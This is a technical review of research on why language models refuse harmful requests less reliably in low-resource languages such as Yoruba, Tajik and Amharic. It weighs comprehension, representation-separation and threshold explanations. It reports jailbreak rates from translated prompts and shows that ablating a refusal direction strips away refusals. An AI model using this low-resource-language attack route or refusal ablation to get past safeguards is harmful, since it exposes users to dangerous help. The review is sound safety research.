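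Across 16 models, the average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in the African languages. Deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%, while jailbroken replies rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. Akinode and colleagues conclude that comprehension is the main bottleneck. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, fits this conclusion best. Its refusals fell from 56% to 18% and its deflections rose from 4% to 44%, while its jailbroken replies barely changed.

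These averages combine sets of prompts with different results, which Akinode and colleagues report separately for nine of the models. On the direct translations, jailbroken replies rose from 6% in English to 15% in the African languages, and deflections rose from 2% to 10%. More than half of the lost refusals became jailbroken replies. On the prompts that Nigerian authors wrote, jailbroken replies fell slightly, from 22% to 20%, and deflections rose from 8% to 23%.

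Part of this difference may come from how Akinode and colleagues built the second set. They used GPT-5.2 to filter out prompts that it refused easily, so the English versions already drew many harmful answers, which left less room for an increase. The direct translations better isolate the effect of language, and they produced comprehension failures and harmful answers at roughly equal rates.

Deflection is also an imperfect sign of poor comprehension. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the harmful prompts in English, which it understands very well, so some deflections must be cautious replies that avoid the request without openly refusing it.

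The harmless prompts avoid most of this problem because there is less reason to evade them. Eight models deflected 13% of the harmless prompts in English and 28% in the African languages. The models therefore reply less well in these languages even when there is nothing to refuse, as would be expected if they understood the languages poorly.

Akinode and colleagues also rewrote the Nigerian authors' prompts as a mixture of English and an African language, which many multilingual people use in everyday speech. Deflections fell. Harmful answers also fell on average in all six models tested, by 1 to 8 points, so more of the replies were refusals. If the models had understood these prompts better but still missed their intent, harmful answers should have risen. The result therefore supports the comprehension view, although English words might also trigger refusal without improving the model's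 understanding of the rest of the prompt.

### Comprehension and refusal, language by language

If poor comprehension causes the refusal gap, models should refuse least in the languages they understand worst. TukaBench allows a rough comparison, with deflection of harmless prompts as the measure of comprehension. The table averages the eight models with results on both harmless and harmful prompts, and uses only direct translations.

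| Language | Harmless prompts deflected | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13% | 92% | 6% |
| Swahili | 18% | 87% | 9% |
| Hausa | 24% | 76% | 15% |
| Igbo | 24% | 74% | 18% |
| Amharic | 31% | 81% | 12% |
| Chichewa | 32% | 68% | 19% |
| Yoruba | 38% | 61% | 24% |

Across the languages other than Amharic, refusal falls steadily as deflection of harmless prompts rises. This is some of the better evidence for the comprehension view, but it covers only six low-resource languages. It also has the same confound as the comparisons of tokenizers, because a language with little pretraining text probably gets little safety training too.

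Other comparisons are less clear. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports a rank correlation of -0.70 between models' general accuracy in ten languages and their rate of unsafe replies. That figure pools several models, so it may partly reflect that more capable models are also safer. Across the nine low-resource languages in Shen and colleagues' study, how often GPT-4 followed prompts was almost uncorrelated with how often it gave harmful replies (r = 0.05). It followed prompts least often in Kamba (65%) and most often in Armenian (82%), but its rates of harmful replies were similar, at 28% in Kamba and 26% in Armenian.

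The available measure of comprehension for the three small models used for the main refusal figures is Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from *Global MMLU* (2024). Aziz and colleagues ran it in the four of their low-resource languages that it covers. The table shows the unmodified models' accuracy, with selectivity in brackets. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Swahili | Sinhala | Amharic | Yoruba |
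|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5% (37.8) | 33.4% (36.1) | 30.3% (2.8) | 25.3% (11.0) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.9% (85.2) | 27.7% (61.2) | 23.1% (58.3) | 23.0% (36.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% (13.9) | 28.0% (29.8) | 26.2% (-1.0) | 27.9% (3.7) |

Gemma must understand a fair amount of Swahili to refuse harmful Swahili prompts as selectively as it does. Yet it scores only a few points above guessing on the Swahili test, so the test must be missing much of what matters for refusal.

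The way Aziz and colleagues ran the test may be part of the reason. They used it only to check that steering did not damage the models' general abilities. They don't report how they worded the questions, whether they included worked examples or how they scored the answers, and they give no English score for comparison. A small model can lose marks for a correct answer if it is in the wrong format.

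*IrokoBench* (2024), a benchmark for African languages, reports that Gemma-2-9B scored 70.7% in English, 46.0% in Swahili, 45.2% in Amharic and 39.5% in Yoruba. The task differs from Global-MMLU, so the scores aren't comparable, but the drop from English is large. This result and the one for Qwen3-8B suggest weak comprehension in small models, and neither depends on Aziz and colleagues' set-up.

Gemma's accuracy ranks the four languages in the same order as its selectivity. In Llama, the two languages with higher accuracy also have much higher selectivity. In Qwen, there is no clear relationship between the two. Comparing Llama with Gemma shows the opposite of what poor comprehension would predict, since Llama is more accurate but less selective than Gemma in every language.

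### Refusal without discrimination in Yoruba

Poor comprehension explains Qwen's behaviour in Yoruba more easily than most alternatives do. Qwen refuses harmful and harmless Yoruba prompts at nearly the same rate, whereas in English it refuses 89.5% of harmful prompts and 0.4% of harmless ones. The harmless prompts are everyday instructions, so a model that recognized even their topics should have refused far fewer of them.

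Some of these replies may not be safety refusals. Aziz and colleagues instructed their judge to count a reply as a refusal if it says that the model cannot help, so the judge could have counted replies saying that the model cannot answer in Yoruba or cannot understand the prompt. This would explain why harmful and harmless prompts got such similar results. Reading a sample of the refusals of harmless prompts and recording the reasons given would show whether this happened.

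The judge's instructions also affect the results for the other languages, because irrelevant, garbled or wrong-language replies count as non-refusals unless they clearly decline. Qwen refuses almost nothing in Amharic, which is a comprehension failure if most of its replies there are incoherent but has another cause if most are useful answers.

### Relevant answers to harmful prompts

The main objection to the comprehension view is that models often give fluent, relevant answers to harmful prompts, which they could not do without understanding the requests. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers each of Hausa and Swahili label a sample of replies from five models. The speakers labelled 47.6% of the Hausa replies as jailbroken and 9.6% as deflected, compared with 29.2% and 9.2% of the Swahili replies. The models seem to have understood the requests about equally well in both languages,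 yet they refused 42.8% in Hausa and 61.6% in Swahili.

Defenders of the view can reply that the models understood the request but missed its intent. Recognizing intent may depend on a few words, and a model can miss those words and still write a relevant answer. TukaBench offers some support, because its harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones in topic and differ mainly in intent. In English, the eight models refused 92% of the harmful prompts and 48% of the harmless ones, a difference of 44 points. The difference averaged 35 points in the African languages and was 28 in Yoruba. The models seem to recognize intent less reliably in these languages, but they still refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones.

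This reply works best for prompts whose harm is subtle. Many prompts in the standard safety datasets are blunt requests for help with something dangerous, so a model that understands the request has also understood most of what makes it harmful. A detailed and accurate answer to such a prompt is hard to reconcile with poor comprehension.

Results from larger models strengthen the objection. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a test of mathematical reasoning in many languages, includes word problems in Amharic, which a model has to understand precisely to solve. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 solved 40.7% of the original problems, and the 27-billion-parameter version solved 71.4%. DeepSeek V3 solved 76.2%, and at least 66% in every altered version of the test. Yet DeepSeek-3.2, a later model in the same series, gave harmful answers to 20% of TukaBench's directly translated prompts in Amharic and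 to none of the English originals.

Some replies also show that the model detected the harm. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models answering in Swahili and Telugu sometimes gave a warning or disclaimer and then provided part of the harmful help. The same happened in Mandarin, so the pattern isn't limited to low-resource languages. A model can attach a standard warning to a sensitive topic without understanding the intent of the request, but when the warning names the specific harm, poor comprehension cannot explain why the model still answered.

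## The case for weak separation away from the shared space

A model can process a request well enough to answer it and still represent it in a part of activation space that safety training hardly touched. On this view, safety training teaches a model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones within the shared semantic space, mostly using prompts in English and a few other languages. A prompt in Tajik or Yoruba produces an activation some distance from that space, where the activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap. A harmful prompt there barely shifts the activation along the refusal direction, so the model answers it as it would a harmless one.

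Wang and colleagues proposed this explanation to reconcile the shared refusal direction with the high compliance they found in Yoruba. A shared mechanism with weak input would explain both results.

### Overlap, misalignment and short distance

"Weak separation" can mean several things. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the refusal direction points along the first, and the model refuses whenever that number exceeds 5. In the table, the spread is how far a typical prompt lies from its group's average.

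| Case | Harmless average | Harmful average | Spread | Silhouette score | AUC along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (0, 0) | (10, 0) | 2 | High | 1 |
| Overlap | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | Near zero | About 0.6 |
| Misalignment | (0, 0) | (0, 10) | 2 | High | 0.5 |
| Short distance | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.5 | High | 1 |

The model refuses harmful prompts in English and almost nothing in the other three cases. With overlap, harmful and harmless prompts are mixed, so no threshold can separate them. With misalignment, the two groups are far apart, but they differ in the second number, which has no effect on refusal. With short distance, every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one but below 5, and a threshold of 2 would restore refusal completely.

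Only overlap and misalignment fit the weak-separation explanation. Short distance fits the rival explanation, in which the model represents the harm but doesn't refuse. Much of the evidence for weak separation comes from measures that cannot distinguish these cases.

### The Yoruba anomaly

Wang and colleagues computed silhouette scores for five languages from activations at the layer where they extracted the refusal direction. The table lists these scores with the compliance rates in brackets.

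| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 (1.9%) | 0.389 (9.6%) | 0.306 (0.4%) |
| German | 0.218 (3.5%) | 0.241 (13.5%) | 0.288 (1.4%) |
| Chinese | 0.227 (11.9%) | 0.196 (14.9%) | 0.283 (3.1%) |
| Thai | 0.241 (10.0%) | 0.214 (21.0%) | 0.276 (4.5%) |
| Yoruba | 0.317 (82.9%) | 0.288 (74.0%) | 0.230 (56.6%) |

Gemma's results fit the explanation. The lower a language's silhouette score, the more often the model complies with harmful prompts, and Yoruba has the lowest score and the highest compliance. English has the highest score in all three models.

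The results for Llama and Qwen don't fit this explanation. If weak separation caused compliance, both models should comply relatively rarely in Yoruba, which has the second-highest silhouette score in each, but they comply far more in Yoruba than in any other language. Llama should comply most in German, which has its lowest score, but it complies with only 3.5% of harmful prompts in German.

Wang and colleagues reply that Yoruba's harmful prompts are "compact but poorly-separated". Clusters that are closer together can still have a higher silhouette score if they are also tighter. For example, if an average German prompt lies 7.8 units from the others in its own cluster and 10 from those in the opposite cluster, its score is 0.22. If the Yoruba distances are 4.1 and 6, the score is 0.32.

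The reply is plausible, but accepting it means dropping most of the claim it is meant to support. How much two clusters overlap depends on the distance between them relative to their spread, which is roughly what the silhouette score measures. If Yoruba's clusters are tight enough to score 0.32, they probably overlap less than the German ones do. The remaining claim is that the Yoruba clusters are a short distance apart, in which case harmful Yoruba prompts could be distinguishable from harmless ones and still fall below the refusal threshold.

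The explanation could still hold if the separation between clusters is misaligned with refusal. The silhouette score uses the whole activation, so the Yoruba clusters might differ mainly in ways that don't affect refusal. Qwen refuses almost indiscriminately in Yoruba despite a silhouette score of 0.288, which suggests something like this.

The anomaly could also be partly an artefact of how Wang and colleagues chose their prompts. When they built each language's direction, they dropped harmful prompts that the model was more likely to answer than refuse, judging by the probabilities for the first token of its reply. In Yoruba, this filter would remove most of the harmful prompts. If the silhouette scores come from the same filtered set, Yoruba's score mainly reflects the few harmful prompts that the model refuses.

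### Answered prompts in the middle

Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along the two axes of greatest variation. The harmful prompts that the models answered always lay between the harmless prompts and the harmful ones that the models refused. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model "struggles to decisively classify them".

If the model couldn't distinguish harmful prompts in low-resource languages from harmless ones, they should lie among the harmless prompts. A position halfway between the harmless prompts and the other harmful ones fits weak separation better than overlap, although a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of what is in an activation.

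A causal test by Wang and colleagues shows that a prompt's position affects whether models refuse it. They took the difference between the average activations of answered and refused harmful prompts. Shifting refused prompts by this difference made the models answer 20% to 70% of them, and shifting answered prompts the other way made the models refuse nearly all of them. These results don't show whether the answered prompts were distinct from harmless ones, because a large enough shift towards refusal makes a model refuse harmless prompts too.

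### Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir

One low-resource language is too few to settle the question. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added three more to PolyRefuse: Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Tajik, a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic; and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Ivanova tested only Qwen2.5-14B, which is twice the size of the Qwen model in the earlier studies.

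| Language | Compliance | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Compliance rises as separation falls, apart from a small reversal between Bashkir and Tajik. This is the clearest pattern in favour of weak separation. Most of the differences are too large to be sampling noise. For example, the 95% confidence interval is 0.155 to 0.195 for Belarusian and 0.061 to 0.082 for Tajik.

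Yoruba is no longer an anomaly in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, which fits the explanation but raises doubts about the measure. Yoruba's silhouette score is 0.085, down from 0.288 in the 7-billion-parameter model. English's score barely changed, and compliance in Yoruba fell only from 74.0% to 61.5%. If the score can drop by more than two-thirds while the model refuses slightly more often, it must depend heavily on something other than what drives refusal, such as the choice of layer.

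Translation is a possible confound, because a bad translation can blur the difference between a harmful and a harmless prompt before the model processes it. Ivanova used Google's translation service and checked the results using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, not of the three languages themselves. Ivanova is least confident about Bashkir, which has the lowest silhouette score.

### Directions taken from Tajik and Bashkir

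Ivanova then extracted a refusal direction from each of four languages and removed each one while the model processed harmful prompts in all four. The table gives the resulting compliance rates, with the unmodified model in the first row.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
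| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The raw rates for Bashkir and Tajik prompts are misleading because compliance was already close to its ceiling. Ivanova therefore computed the share of the remaining room that each removal used up:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

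Here $c$ is the compliance rate as a fraction. Removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance on Tajik prompts from 0.920 to 0.965, which is only 4.5 percentage points but more than half of the largest possible increase. Removing the Tajik direction did not change compliance on Tajik prompts, so $\Delta$ is 0. Removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse Bashkir prompts more often, and $\Delta$ is -1.30.

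Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very high compliance do not reliably affect refusal in any language. That seems right for Bashkir but a little too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance on Belarusian prompts from 24.7% to 71.9%, which is 63% of the largest possible increase, and on English prompts from 4.9% to 33.2%. The Tajik direction evidently contains part of the refusal mechanism.

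These directions could fail even if the model represents harm clearly in Tajik or Bashkir, because the method can find a refusal direction only if the model treats harmful and harmless prompts differently. In Tajik, the model answers 92% of the harmful prompts, so the difference between the two averages contains little information about refusal, even if it contains a good deal about harm. The filter used by Wang and colleagues may also leave only a handful of Tajik or Bashkir prompts, which would make the averages noisy.

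Wang and colleagues described the directions of all the languages they plotted, including Yoruba, as roughly parallel. But at layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, only the Belarusian direction pointed the same way. The Bashkir direction had a cosine similarity of about -0.01 with the English one, so the two were unrelated.

The directions agreed better at other layers. Bashkir's similarity to English peaked around layers 35 to 40, while Tajik's peak shifted less, to around layers 20 to 25. Comparing the directions at a single layer can therefore miss a signal at other layers. Bashkir's late peak fits the idea that the model might need more layers to assemble the meaning of a prompt when tokenization fragments it, but Tajik's early peak is the opposite of what that idea would predict.

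Alignment with the English direction at the extraction layer is also a poor guide to what a direction does. The Tajik direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, yet removing it suppressed a large share of refusals in Belarusian. Refusal may depend on more than one direction. If it does, prompts in another language could still trigger the refusal mechanism even when that language's direction has low cosine similarity with the English one.

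### Angles between harmfulness subspaces

*Minionese* examines more languages, 18 of them, grouped into four tiers from high-resource to low-resource. The lowest tier contains Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere.

*Minionese* pairs each of its 385 harmful prompts with a harmless version of the same length and structure, changing only the harmful phrases. This makes its prompts better suited to measuring separation than those in PolyRefuse, where the harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and style. The choice of harmless prompts matters because, according to *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), representations of harm deteriorate from high-resource to low-resource languages when the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones.

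For every language and layer, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that multiply each number in an activation by a weight and add up the results to predict whether the prompt is harmful. The weights of a probe form a vector, and the main directions among these vectors make up what *Minionese* calls the harmfulness subspace of that language. They then compared each subspace with the English one by its first principal angle, the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other:

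$$\cos\theta = \max_{u,\,w}\; u^\top w$$

Here $u$ is a unit vector from the English subspace and $w$ is a unit vector from the other language's subspace. If each subspace is a single line, $\theta$ is the ordinary angle between the lines. An angle of 0° means the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means every vector in one is perpendicular to every vector in the other.

In the high-resource tier, the angles to the English direction were between 40° and 65°, depending on the model. In the lowest tier, they were about 85° to 90° in all three models. A harm signal of length 10 has a component of 6.4 along the English direction at an angle of 50°, but only 0.9 at 85°. This misalignment would explain how a model could register harm in Yoruba without the signal reaching a refusal mechanism that responds to the English direction.

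However, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, so the angles in the lowest tier are near what chance would produce. The model may represent harm in Yoruba along a different direction, or the Yoruba probe may be mostly noise. Two probes may also diverge even if the model represents harm the same way in both languages, because with 770 prompts and thousands of numbers per activation, many different sets of weights can sort the same prompts correctly.

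Some of the measured angle between languages must be irrelevant to refusal. The high-resource languages lie 40° to 65° from English, yet removing the English refusal direction nearly eliminates refusal in German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Training two probes on different halves of the English prompts and measuring the angle between them would show how much of the angle between languages comes from the method.

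### Separation by tier

*Minionese* also reports silhouette scores, computed after projecting the activations onto the harmfulness subspace. The projection removes much of the variation in topic and phrasing that complicates the PolyRefuse scores. Separation was high and stable in the two upper tiers and fell from the third tier down. In Guaraní, the scores were near zero or negative at every layer in all three models. If this result holds up, harmful and harmless prompts in Guaraní clearly overlap in this subspace.

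*Minionese* puts Swahili in the third resource tier with Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, but its separation was much lower than theirs in all three models. Compliance was also unusually high, at 96% of harmful Swahili prompts for Qwen and 95% for Aya. A general shortage of training text would not explain why Swahili differs from the other languages in its tier, so its low separation and low refusal together support the weak-separation explanation.

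On average, harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together along the main refusal direction in other languages than in English. The margin between them in English was 9.7 in Qwen, 6.1 in Aya and 2.8 in Llama. Averaged over the other languages, it was 5.3, 3.8 and 0.75. In the lowest tier and in Swahili, it was close to zero. *Minionese* concludes that the representation of harm has collapsed in the lowest tier, while in the third tier a usable signal often exists but falls short of the threshold. Its probe results were strong in most languages but approached chance in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu, which is consistent with this conclusion.

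These patterns appear when comparing languages within a model, but comparisons between models support the explanation less well. Aya had the largest difference in separation between the highest and lowest tiers, yet it complied with only about 35% of directly translated prompts in the lowest tier, compared with about 55% for Qwen and nearly 80% for Llama. If weak separation were the main cause, Aya should have been the least safe of the three. This objection isn't strong, because another summary in the same paper, which also covers prompts altered in other ways, shows Aya complying in nearly all lowest-tier cases.

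*Minionese* also found that the tiers had reached their final order by the middle layers and that separation in the lower tiers didn't recover in later layers. The angles were stable across layers too. Both results conflict with the late peak Ivanova reported for Bashkir. The two studies used different models and measures and had only English and Yoruba in common, so it is hard to say which pattern is typical.

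### How much of the English signal remains

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* measures misalignment more directly. It uses Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili translations of a published set of questions that models should not answer. Native speakers corrected the translations and also wrote a localized version of each question, which kept the harmful intent but changed the wording and setting to suit the local culture.

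The researchers computed the difference in means for English, $r_{\text{en}}$, and for each other language, $r_{\ell}$, without scaling either to length one. They then measured how much of the English direction each language retained:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_{\text{en}}} = \cos\theta \times \frac{\lVert r_{\ell} \rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}} \rVert}$$

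The right-hand side shows that the percentage depends on both the angle $\theta$ between the directions and their relative lengths. It would be 100% if harmful prompts in a language moved the activation exactly as far along the English direction as they do in English. The table gives the percentage for the literal translations at layer 16.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
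| Amharic | 2.1% | -7.4% | -1.2% |
| Hausa | -0.6% | -1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | -7.4% | 27.3% | -1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%, and six are negative, meaning that harmful prompts lay slightly closer to the harmless end than safe prompts did. Localizing the prompts made little difference to most of these values, so cultural wording is not the main reason for the loss.

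Dividing each retained value by its cosine similarity gives the relative lengths, which range from about 0.28 to 0.60. Harmful and safe prompts are closer together in these languages than in English, but not drastically so. On these figures, nearly all of the loss comes from the angle, so misalignment explains the failure more than short distance does.

Swahili in Llama is the exception, with a cosine similarity of 0.46 to English and a retained value of 27.3%. Both studies cover Llama and Qwen in Swahili and Amharic, and in Aziz and colleagues' refusal figures, Llama in Swahili is also by far the most selective of these four pairs. This fits the explanation fairly well, although four pairs are thin evidence.

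Such low values can occur without any failure in the model. The subtraction picks up every difference between harmful and safe prompts, including topic and style. If harmful and safe prompts differ in other ways in Hausa than they do in English, the Hausa and English directions will diverge even if the model represents harm identically in both languages. PolyRefuse largely avoids this problem because it uses the same prompts in every language. The choice of layer also affects the values, as Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik show.

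The paper also reports that the prompts in most of these languages formed their own compact clusters, away from the harmful English prompts, when plotted on axes derived from English. This held even for AfriqueQwen, a version of Qwen adapted to African languages. But refusal depends on whether the step from harmless to harmful goes in the same direction as in English. Distance from English does not necessarily impair it, since the German and Thai clusters also lie away from English and refusal is unimpaired in both languages.

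The paper's cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 compare literal with localized prompts in the same language, so they do not show that Hausa prompts are aligned with English ones. Similarities between English and the other languages were mostly near zero. The abstract cites the high similarities to describe literal and localized prompts as semantically aligned, and suggests that the models encode the harmful concepts without routing them to safety mechanisms. Even within a language, the high similarities prove little, because the researchers subtracted the same average of safe prompts from both versions. If the safe prompts are about quite different subjects, both differences will point away from them in nearly the same direction, regardless of how the model represents harm.

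Individual features may also be misaligned between languages. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into thousands of components, called features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. In an exploratory test on Gemma-2-2B, a feature that accompanied refusal in English tended to accompany compliance in Japanese. Japanese is a high-resource language and the model is very small, so this is only weak evidence that features can change meaning between languages.

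### Training for wider separation

All of this evidence is correlational except for the steering tests, and those mostly concern the refusal direction, not separation. A stronger test would be to increase the separation and measure whether refusal improves. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, comes closest to this.

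Its central measure, the spatial margin, is how far harmful prompts lie from the region that harmless prompts occupy. The spatial margin gap is how much smaller that margin is in another language than in English. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages lay much closer to the harmless region, and the size of the gap correlated strongly with the share of harmful prompts that succeeded.

The researchers then used the gap as a training signal. For each example, their method compares the margin in the target language with the margin in English, using the English geometry as the reference. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this training cut the success rate of harmful prompts in low-resource languages to near zero, often to zero, while general multilingual performance remained strong.

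The weak-separation explanation predicts this result. But moving harmful prompts away from harmless ones would also fix the short-distance case, since it could raise the harmful prompts' scores above the threshold even if they were already distinct from the harmless ones. Low-resource AUC measured before the training would distinguish the two explanations. A value near 0.5 would mean that the training had created the distinction, and a value near 1 would mean that it had amplified an existing one.

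Better separation can also be a by-product of safety training. *MPO* (2025) trained models on a different signal, the reward gap, which measures how strongly a model prefers a safe reply to an unsafe one. Afterwards, the model distinguished safe from unsafe replies in Swahili more clearly, even though the training did not target the geometry of the activations. If training that targets replies also widens separation, finding wider separation alongside more refusals doesn't show that the separation caused the refusals.

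Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, challenge another part of the explanation, the claim that low-resource prompts lie outside the shared space. They identify a "semantic bottleneck" in the middle layers, where activations are organized more by meaning than by language. On their account, a Swahili prompt can reach this shared space and still not trigger refusal, because safety training remains tied to high-resource languages instead of to the shared understanding. They report that harmful prompts in Swahili still succeeded about half the time after such training.

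## The case that harm is represented but does not trigger refusal

A model may represent a request in Swahili or Khmer as harmful and still answer it. On this view, harmful prompts in low-resource languages move the activation further along the harmfulness direction than harmless prompts do, but not far enough for the model to refuse.

A model that distinguishes harmful Khmer prompts from harmless ones but doesn't refuse the harmful ones may need only a stronger signal or a lower threshold for refusal. If separation is weak, the model must first learn to tell the prompts apart, which probably takes a lot of Khmer text. Aziz and colleagues make the main case that models represent harm in low-resource languages without refusing, building on earlier evidence that this can happen in English.

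### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Chat software wraps each request in a template, whose closing tokens mark where the user's text ends and the model's reply should begin. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Both positions are at or after the end of the request, so both can carry information about all of it.

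Prompts that a model handles correctly cannot separate harm from refusal, because the model refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones. The informative prompts are the mistakes: harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, such as a question about how to "kill" the lights in a room. Zhao and colleagues measured which group of correctly handled prompts each mistake resembled more:

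$$m(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

Here $h$ is the prompt's activation and each $\mu$ is the average activation of a group. A positive value means the prompt is more like the refused harmful prompts.

At the end of the request, activations grouped mostly by whether the prompt was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful prompt or refused a harmless one. At the end of the template, they grouped instead by whether the model was about to refuse, though in Llama-2 this change appeared only in the later layers.

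Zhao and colleagues confirmed the difference by steering models with a harmfulness direction, computed at the end of the request, and a refusal direction, computed at the end of the template. In Llama-3, adding either one made the model refuse most harmless requests (94% and 100% at the best layers). Counting refusals therefore could not distinguish the two directions, so the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This means the harmfulness direction changed the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mainly made it produce words of refusal.

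A model can also stop refusing harmful requests while still representing them as harmful. Zhao and colleagues trained models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their activations at the end of each request still represented it as harmful. Under this explanation, models similarly represent harmful requests in low-resource languages as harmful, but they never learned to refuse them reliably.

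Not all failures to refuse fit this pattern. Zhao and colleagues also used $m$, averaged over the layers, to classify requests as harmful or harmless. Among the harmful requests that the models had answered, this method correctly classified 93.9% for Llama-2 but only 59.3% for Llama-3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. In the two newer models, many of the answered requests looked more harmless than harmful even at the position where harm is easiest to read. The cut-off may explain some of these errors, since Zhao and colleagues set it at zero and say this may not be the best value.

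Later work finds the same split in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer. In some cases, altering the computation at a single later layer changed whether the model refused.

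How far the two directions separate also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) found that they are closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and diverge most in the late layers, and it found a similar structure in five model families. This complicates the evidence from low-resource languages, which comes mainly from the middle layers.

### A direction from ten languages

Aziz and colleagues designed a test of whether a direction computed from high-resource languages separates harmful from harmless prompts in Amharic or Sinhala. The direction should fail to do so if low-resource prompts lack a usable representation of harm, so the test could have disproved their explanation.

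For each model, the experiment used a direction pooled from ten high-resource languages, at the layer where removing it had reduced refusal most. In Qwen and Gemma, removing this direction suppressed refusal more than removing one derived from English alone, while in Llama the two were equally effective.

They then scored test prompts in all 23 languages along this direction. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the lowest values in low-resource languages were far above chance. AUC was also high in some languages where the models seldom refused. The direction came only from high-resource prompts, so it could not have been fitted to quirks of the low-resource ones.

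The result is evidence against both heavy overlap and misalignment, since either would bring the AUC close to 0.5 along a direction that refusal depends on. However, *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* argues that the AUC does not show that the representation is intact, because the harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are easy to tell apart from the harmful ones.

Another complication is that Aziz and colleagues, following Arditi and colleagues, measure at the final token, which Zhao and colleagues associate more with refusal than with harm. Even if answered harmful prompts resemble harmless ones at that token, the AUC can still be high. Suppose harmless prompts score between -2 and 2, and refused harmful prompts average 10. An answered harmful prompt that scores 4 is closer to the harmless average than to the refused average, but it still scores above every harmless prompt. Wang and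 colleagues' plots show answered harmful prompts in roughly this intermediate position.

The harmfulness score that Aziz and colleagues report could therefore actually measure a weak refusal signal. That signal would still fall below the threshold for refusal, but this would not show that the model had represented the harm but failed to refuse. Repeating the test at the end of the request, in the same low-resource languages, would help settle this.

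### Lower scores in low-resource languages

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but the most visible change is in their level. In Gemma, harmful prompts have a lower average score in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, though they remain distinguishable from harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen and Llama.

They tested whether the lower scores matter by adding increasing amounts of the direction to the activations and counting refusals of harmful prompts. In Qwen, refusal rose in every tier, but it peaked at a larger addition in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, as expected if low-resource prompts start further below the threshold. The amount needed also varied between models. Whether steering along this direction can restore refusal without making the model refuse harmless prompts is a separate question.

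The explanation also makes a more precise prediction, which this test does not settle. If the threshold is the same in every language, the extra amount needed to trigger refusal in a language should match the drop in its scores. If Khmer needed much more than that, either its threshold would have to be higher or something else would have to be blocking refusal.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* contains one clear example of scores falling while harmful and safe prompts remain distinct. In Llama, Swahili prompts had negative scores along the English refusal direction, but harmful ones still scored well above safe ones. In Amharic, however, harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average than safe ones at layer 16 in both Llama and Qwen, which would normally mean an AUC below 0.5. Aziz and colleagues report AUCs well above chance for Amharic in the same two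 models. The prompts, the layers and the languages used to compute the directions all differ, so it is hard to say which result to rely on.

### A worked example

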